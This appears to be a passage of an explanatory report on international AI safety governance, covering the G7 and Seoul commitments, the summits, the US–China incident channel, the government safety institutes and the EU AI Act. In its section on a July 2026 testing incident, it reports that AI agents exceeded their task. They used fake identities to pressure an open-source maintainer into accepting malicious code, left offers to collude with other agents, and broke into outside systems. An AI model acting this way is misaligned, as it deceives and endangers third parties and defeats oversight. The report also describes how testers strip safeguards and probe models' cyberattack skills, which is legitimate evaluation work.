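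On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, the G7 countries published a far more detailed document, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (European Commission, 2023). Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the same day. The code came out of talks that Japan had started as G7 chair, and it later became part of a wider package that the group's digital ministers endorsed on 1 December (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*).

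The Bletchley text is mostly about what governments intend to do, whereas the Hiroshima code is about what developers should do. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out the code's 11 actions in *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Eight closely match promises that American companies had made to the White House that summer, from red-team tests to work on the climate crisis. The G7 added three more, on risk management policies, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

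The code is also more specific about danger. Developers should test at several points before release, and they should look for:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- the ability to find and exploit software flaws
- effects of "system interaction and tool use", such as control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
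- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or a whole field of activity

The third item is unusual for 2023, because it concerns what a model can do once someone connects it to other systems.

All of this is voluntary, and the code lets each jurisdiction carry it out in its own way. The G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it. This led to a questionnaire run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which opened in February 2025. About 20 organisations published answers in the first round. The OECD does not audit the answers, so they are a useful record of what companies say they do but much weaker evidence that they do it.

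### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly online. Its most important result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to. They included the leading American developers, Zhipu AI from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to the 20 that CSIS gives.

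The companies first reaffirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House promises of 2023 almost item by item. They then made new commitments in eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes. The policy archive AGORA reproduces these paragraphs in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

1. **Companies identify, assess and manage risks.** They assess a model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They set limits on severe risk, explain how they will stay within those limits, and say what they will do if they can't.
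2. **Companies are accountable.** They assign people, responsibilities and enough money to keep the first set of promises.
3. **Companies are transparent.** They publish how they are carrying out the promises, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

Each company had to publish a safety framework, a document covering all this, before the next summit in France.

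The central promise requires a company to decide in advance at what point a severe risk from a model would be "intolerable" unless reduced. The company must then monitor how close each model comes to that point, add safeguards, and continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below that point. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

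Suppose a company decides not to accept a model that can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a known pathogen, and tests show that its new model can. The company adds filters that block such questions, then pays specialists to try to get past them. It can release the model and keep its word only if the specialists fail or retraining fixes the problem. The promise not to develop such a model matters because even an unreleased model could cause harm during a test, or someone could steal its weights.

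The limit in this example is a capability, which a company can test for directly. The commitments also allow limits based on estimated risk. A company could say that it accepts no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. This would make it much clearer what risk society is being asked to accept, but such a limit is very hard to apply because nobody has good data on how often a given capability leads to an attack.

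Whichever kind of limit a company chooses, the company also runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards work. Governments may give "input" on the limits as appropriate, but they don't approve them. The commitments also let a company change its approach later if it explains why in public. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. This is a reasonable response to competition, because holding back one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every company reserves the same right, one careless developer can lead all the others to weaken their requirements.

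At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk ahead of the French summit, which could have reduced this problem. China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. The French summit ended without shared thresholds, so each company continued to set its own limits.

Critics doubted voluntary promises from the start. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of the four developers that offered pre-release access at Bletchley had not yet given it to Britain's new institute. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

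### How the signatories did

The French summit opened on 10 February 2025. METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, keeps a running comparison of published frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR notes which components each framework contains, such as capability thresholds or conditions for stopping development, but doesn't grade them. The March 2025 edition listed 12 companies with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All 12 had signed at Seoul or joined later, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories met the deadline. The eight missing companies included IBM, Mistral, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories.

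Counting 12 is slightly generous because it includes xAI, Elon Musk's company, which published only a draft on the day the summit opened. xAI said the draft applied to future models and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline too and published the final version in August.

The deadline nevertheless seems to have had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments can't have prompted those. But Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, and it is hard to think of another reason for so many to appear at once. None of the White House promises of 2023 had a deadline, and the value of setting one is probably the clearest lesson from Seoul for anyone who writes voluntary commitments.

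Several groups have tried to judge how good the frameworks are. They measure different things:

| Tracker | Who runs it | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Tracker | The Midas Project, a US watchdog group | Its staff compare each company's published policy with the Seoul text and give a letter grade | Anthropic B–, other leading developers C or worse |
| Framework ratings | SaferAI, a French non-profit | Its researchers score 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries | 8 to 35 per cent |
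| AI Safety Index, summer 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A panel of outside experts grades seven companies on 33 indicators, many of them beyond the Seoul promises | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C–, the rest lower |

The SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is the most informative about the promise on intolerable risk. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have to state how much risk they accept and show that they stay below it. They found that almost no AI company states its tolerance for risk in numbers or specifies the capability at which it would pause development. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying their competitors, but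 about half of what the criteria require was missing from every framework.

All three groups that produced these scores campaign or advise on AI risk and tend to favour stricter precautions. A company could fairly reply that aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. The first two trackers also grade only what companies have written.

There is less evidence about how the companies have behaved. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March and published a first, brief safety document about three weeks later. The company said it was honouring its commitments. Both positions are defensible, because the companies promised at Seoul to be transparent but never said how soon after a release. No one is responsible for settling such disputes. Anthropic's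 decision in April 2026 to limit Mythos to selected partners comes closest to a company acting on the central promise, but it only restricted who could use a model that Anthropic had already developed.

Some of the Seoul commitments later became legal duties in the EU and in US states. If those laws don't cover a company, there is still no one with the authority to decide whether it has kept its commitments.

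### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also wanted a common account of the science. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament announced a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The report would summarize current research on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses.

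An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts, and the second in February 2026, with more than 100. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Staff at Britain's AI institute run the secretariat. Bengio and the writers make the final decisions on content, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. Governments therefore can't delete findings they dislike from the AI report, but they also find it easier to ignore because they never approved it.

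The report describes the evidence, including where researchers disagree, but makes no policy recommendations. This follows from the Bletchley mandate, which was to build a shared understanding among countries that had just insisted on making their own rules. China, the EU and the United States could all nominate experts to a report on whether models help people make weapons, but would probably not have done so for a report on whether to license models. Recommendations would also have required judgements that scientists have no special authority to make, such as how much economic growth a country should give up for a given reduction in risk.

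Despite this restriction, a description of the evidence can rule out some arguments. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, while governments that wait for proof may find that a dangerous capability has already spread. They don't take a side, but a minister who has read the report can't easily claim that waiting is free of risk.

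The report depends on continued government support. The United States nominated an adviser for the first edition but not for the second, and TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition. American researchers still took part, so the science probably suffered little. But the report was meant to be a shared account, and it no longer had the backing of the country with most of the leading developers.

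### Paris and Delhi

After Seoul the summits moved away from severe risk, and the groups of countries that signed also changed:

| Summit | Who agreed the main declaration | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | No |
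| Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and put jobs, energy use, culture and public-interest AI on the agenda alongside safety. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI and argued that Europe had to simplify its rules to keep up. There was a serious case for a broader agenda. Most countries had not been at Bletchley, and many of those that came to Paris cared more about getting access to AI than about restraining models they didn't have. People who study discrimination and working conditions had also complained since 2023 that predictions of catastrophe drew attention away from harms that were already happening.

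The new US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States did not sign the final statement. Britain did not sign either, but for almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

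Critics objected mainly to the timing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" because models were improving quickly and governments had made little progress on the dangers. The companies' safety frameworks had been due that week, but the governments that had asked for them published no assessment of which had arrived or how good they were, leaving non-profits to do that work.

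India, the first host from the developing world, called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Its government wanted to spread the benefits of AI through affordable computing power, models that work in more languages, and uses in farming, health and education. At the summit, leading developers signed new voluntary commitments to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in languages other than English. Both are worthwhile, since safeguards tested mostly in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili, but neither addresses intolerable risk.

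The United States signed the Delhi declaration, probably because it required so little. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the same summit that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, thought the voluntary agreements had some value and urged countries to make them binding.

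More countries signed at Delhi than at Bletchley, but the Delhi text contains less about severe risk. A summit that needs 88 participants to agree, including one that rejects global rules altogether, will struggle to produce anything stricter than its most reluctant participant wants.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations includes the many countries that were not invited to Bletchley or Seoul. On 26 August 2025 its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of the evidence. The Dialogue is a forum where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

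The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, as must those of Bengio's team. They cover a wider subject, including economic and social effects as well as safety, but the resolution excludes military uses of AI from the work of both bodies. The panel and Bengio's team clearly risk duplicating each other's work. Bengio sits on the UN panel too, which may help the two groups avoid contradicting each other. The UN's membership gives the panel's findings a standing in poorer countries that a report run from London may not have.

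The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Neither UN body can impose rules, since one writes reports and the other holds meetings. But the vote means that the UN process, like the second edition of Bengio's report, lacks the support of the United States, the government best placed to influence the leading developers.

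Trump repeated the objection at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By then, however, his administration was negotiating directly with China.

### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. No regular process followed. The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later.

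The US and Chinese governments announced separately that there would be a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", which was Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

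The main purpose of a channel like this is to prevent a misunderstanding. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese power station, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might assume that Washington had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an event is not an attack. A prompt message could help, but the other side might not believe it, because a government that had launched an attack would also have good reason to blame a runaway agent.

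Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said that each country should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before a government can send such a warning, a company has to notice what its agent has done and report it, and officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

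The United States has no such federal rule. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that this is a more urgent problem than the hotline, because companies in both countries don't supply the information it would carry. They note that bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several agencies and has no specialised safety body. Events in the United States in 2026 support their argument. The State Department learned about the false visa applications about five months after they began, and a warning to Beijing that took as long would not have prevented a crisis.

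The threshold for sending a notice is also undecided. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This narrower test would reserve the line for emergencies, but it would exclude the early break-ins that show a system is getting out of control. Officials may still prefer it, because each notice reveals something about what a country's models can do and how well their developers supervise them.

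Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", in the wording of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found this agreement in none of the written statements from the talks. Without a text, nobody can tell what counts as a major operation, or whether a person who approves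 a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is "involved".

Relations between the United States and China limit what the two can agree on. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations would allow.

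Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what a country should do after receiving a warning.

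## What could government AI safety institutes find out, and what could they not stop?

Before a government can act against a dangerous model or warn other governments about it, it needs people who can test what the model does. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do this in November 2023. The two institutes have since tested dozens of models, many of them before release, and the British one has published some of the clearest evidence on what frontier models can do in a cyberattack. But both depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and neither can delay a release.

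### The British institute

Britain's institute started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the dangers of a race to build more capable AI, became its chair in June. The government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. The civil service employed hardly anyone who had worked on frontier models, so the taskforce hired researchers from AI companies and universities.

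At the Bletchley summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first publicly backed body of its kind, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Its job was to test advanced models, research AI safety, and share its findings with ministers, other governments and the public. The government said the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe.

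On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, working jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

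UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw a shift from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute criticised the defence partnership in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), arguing that frontier models have their own security weaknesses.

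Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and he seems to have been right about its main research. Ten days after the renaming, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute kept studying that possibility, and its most striking finding of 2026 was an example of it. Those who had hoped the institute would study discrimination had the best reason to be disappointed.

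### The American institute

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute could draw on NIST's expertise, but it had little authority because companies mostly adopt NIST's standards by choice.

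Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its new mandate also included assessing foreign AI systems and defending American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. In September it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

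The restrictions of 2026 changed CAISI much more than its new name had. In April the White House removed the centre's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that testing continued internally.

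By November the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still had no permanent head, because Burns's successor had resigned after a few months. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

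The centre needed the money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press. Transformer, probably using a different figure for the British budget, puts the ratio at almost six to one and says the British institute has more than three times the staff.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. After the latest renaming, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released a chemistry test built with the centre. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 frontier models got roughly half right, and the best model got about 67 per cent right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered a question even when they had identified it as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions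 private so that developers could not train their models on them.

### How a test before release works

Companies and institutes keep most details of their agreements confidential, but a pre-deployment test generally has five steps.

1. The company agrees to give access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, which makes five companies in total. Officials later had CAISI take down the announcement of the three newer agreements.

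2. The company supplies a version of the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often reduce or remove the safeguards. A model that refuses every question about pathogens reveals little about how much it knows, and an attacker might find a way round the refusals. To find out how well the safeguards work, testers also need the version that ordinary customers will get.

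3. The testers set it tasks. Some are questions in biology or chemistry that specialists have written. In others the model works as an agent and has to break into a practice network. Testers may also spend days trying to talk the model out of its refusals.

4. The institute reports to the company, which may fix a problem before release. The public learns what the institute or the company decides to publish. Transformer found that the companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing, since officials stopped it from publishing at about the time these models came out.

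5. The company decides whether to release the model.

The fourth step can lead to improvements. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

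By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Outsiders can't calculate how often these tests led to a fix, because most of the results are secret.

### The simulated attack on a company

The British institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it can compare each new model with earlier ones. It received early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and published its results in April 2026.

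Part of the evaluation used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of them.

A real attack is harder because the attacker has to carry out many such steps in a row. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore included a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A model that had a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and could not try again would finish all 32 only about 3 per cent of the time.

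Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. The institute expects that more tokens would have produced better results.

The simulated company was an easy target, however, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. This conclusion is narrower than many of the alarming claims made about Mythos that spring, though it still applies to a great many companies.

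A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The earlier version's three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and the newer version's six with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that simulation before. The results show that a test of one version can be out of date within weeks, even when the product's name stays the same.

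### The July 2026 incident

In the simulated attacks, the models did what the testers had asked. In July 2026 the institute found that agents had also taken actions that nobody had asked for and that affected people outside the test.

The institute compared two practice networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It gave the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as its agreements allow.

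On the morning of 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They ended all the runs within an hour, then searched the records. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), they found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. The first had taken place on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two.

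In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, who refused to approve the change. The agent also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of harm to anyone, but it said that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

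The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This isn't a reliable measure of how often the model misbehaves, because most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, and some later runs built on what that agent had left behind. The tests also used models with the filters switched off, which customers can't buy.

The institute blamed its own design for part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and the instructions did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to complete it properly. The institute could not establish whether the agents had treated the people they contacted as real or as part of the exercise. The answer matters for interpreting the deception, though the effect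 on the maintainer would have been much the same either way.

The institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered them alongside similar findings from another testing organisation. The institute said it would allow internet access only where testers could justify it, monitor agents while they work, and check that tasks can be solved as intended. It also planned an independent review by METR.

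These are sensible changes, but they involve a trade-off. If the institute had blocked the internet from the start, it would have protected the maintainer but probably learned nothing about what these agents do to strangers. Testers will have to build imitations of the internet realistic enough to bring out the same behaviour.

### The international network

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to connect their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed on a statement about how to assess risks from advanced AI. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

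The network's most useful work is its joint tests, in which several institutes run the same exercises and compare results. The first used Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and showed that small differences in how institutes set up a test could change the score. The second compared safeguards in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, examined agents, including whether they leak private data or assist with fraud. Its participants found that testers should study every step an agent takes as well as the final result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, made the same point to the Associated Press in 2026, saying that an agent may book the correct flight and still make a huge mistake along the way.

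Work on testing methods is useful because two governments can hardly agree that a model is too dangerous if their tests produce different results. But these exercises used models that were already available, and they did not set a common threshold for danger. The British and American institutes went further on their own in late 2024, when they jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published the results.

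In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

### Access, time and the power to say no

The institutes can test models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, without the company's consent, but once such a model has been released, nobody can withdraw it if a test finds a problem.

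Testers also have little time. The two institutes warned in their joint 2024 reports that they had worked for a limited period with finite resources. Short tests tend to make a model look less capable than it is because testers are still learning how to get the best out of it, whereas an attacker with a stolen or released model has no deadline. The results on The Last Ones also suggest that short tests understate what a model can do, since Mythos Preview kept making progress for as long as the institute let it work.

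After the July incident, the British institute could disable the most capable models on its own systems but had no authority over anyone else's. The British government has not introduced the bill it promised on the most powerful models.

In the United States, other officials did restrict models in June 2026. The government's own experts at CAISI seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the export-control directive took it offline. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

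### Would compulsory access work better?

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that it obtained cooperation that a law might have prevented. Developers gave the institutes unreleased models with the safeguards removed, which are among the most sensitive things an AI company owns. Developers might have been far less open with an inspector who could block a product. Companies dealing with a regulator often let lawyers decide what to hand over, and engineers who know a model's weaknesses may learn not to mention them. Voluntary agreements are also quick to change. NIST says it wrote the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

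Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. OpenAI defended CAISI when the White House restricted it, which companies rarely do for an agency they resent. Analysts quoted by Hindustan Times also thought developers might change their release plans if they feared security officials would judge a model risky and delay it.

But a less favourable reading of OpenAI's support is that a company has little to fear from a tester that can't stop it. A developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop at any time, and the careless developers whose models most need testing are probably the least likely to volunteer. The private evaluation firms that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted have the same weakness, because the companies can limit their access or dismiss them. Drug and aviation regulators can require evidence and refuse approval, and companies still give them enormous amounts of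 technical detail.

The strongest argument for relying on consent concerns the power to block a product, but a law could require access without giving testers that power. An institute would receive every model above some threshold for a guaranteed period and publish what it safely could, while a different authority decided whether to act. Companies would probably still be somewhat less candid, because they would worry about what that authority might do with the findings. But they already had this worry in June 2026, when no law guaranteed testers access or set out how officials would reach a decision.

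Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in August, in a letter described in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a law setting out how the government evaluates frontier models. Neither Britain nor the United States has tried compulsory testing, so nobody knows how much it would reduce cooperation. The EU may provide the first evidence, because its AI Office has the legal power to demand access to models.

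## How did the EU extend its AI law to the most capable models?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Parliament and the member states spent much of 2023 arguing over whether to regulate the models themselves. They settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

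### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", the use for which a provider offers a system. A provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping to run a power grid. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most other systems would face few or no new duties.

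Regulating AI by its use works well for a product with one job. Software that recognises shapes in pictures is harmless when it sorts holiday photos but could be dangerous when it looks for tumours.

The proposal regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, which didn't suit general-purpose models because their developers have no single use in mind. If a small firm had built a tool for ranking CVs on top of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the firm would have carried all the high-risk duties and OpenAI none, even though only OpenAI could inspect the training data or retrain the model. Lawmakers could instead have treated every general-purpose model as high-risk, but then developers would have had to assess every use that anyone might think of. The proposal also didn't address dangers that come from a model's own abilities, such as helping someone make pathogens, because nobody markets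 a model for that purpose.

### The 2023 negotiation

The member states agreed on their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. They wanted to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted the developer of any "foundation model", large or small, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

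By October negotiators were discussing a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy rejected it in November. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish a standard description of each model and face no penalties at first. They argued that risk comes from how people use a model, so regulating the models themselves contradicted the Act's design. France and Germany also wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, their respective companies, which were among Europe's few serious developers. Both governments feared that compliance would cost these companies more, relative to their size, than it would cost OpenAI or Google.

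Parliament's negotiators replied that self-regulation would leave thousands of smaller European companies responsible for model flaws they couldn't fix. They had the better argument about who should fix those flaws, since usually only the model's developer can. But the three governments were right that Parliament's version would have put heavy duties on many models that posed no unusual danger.

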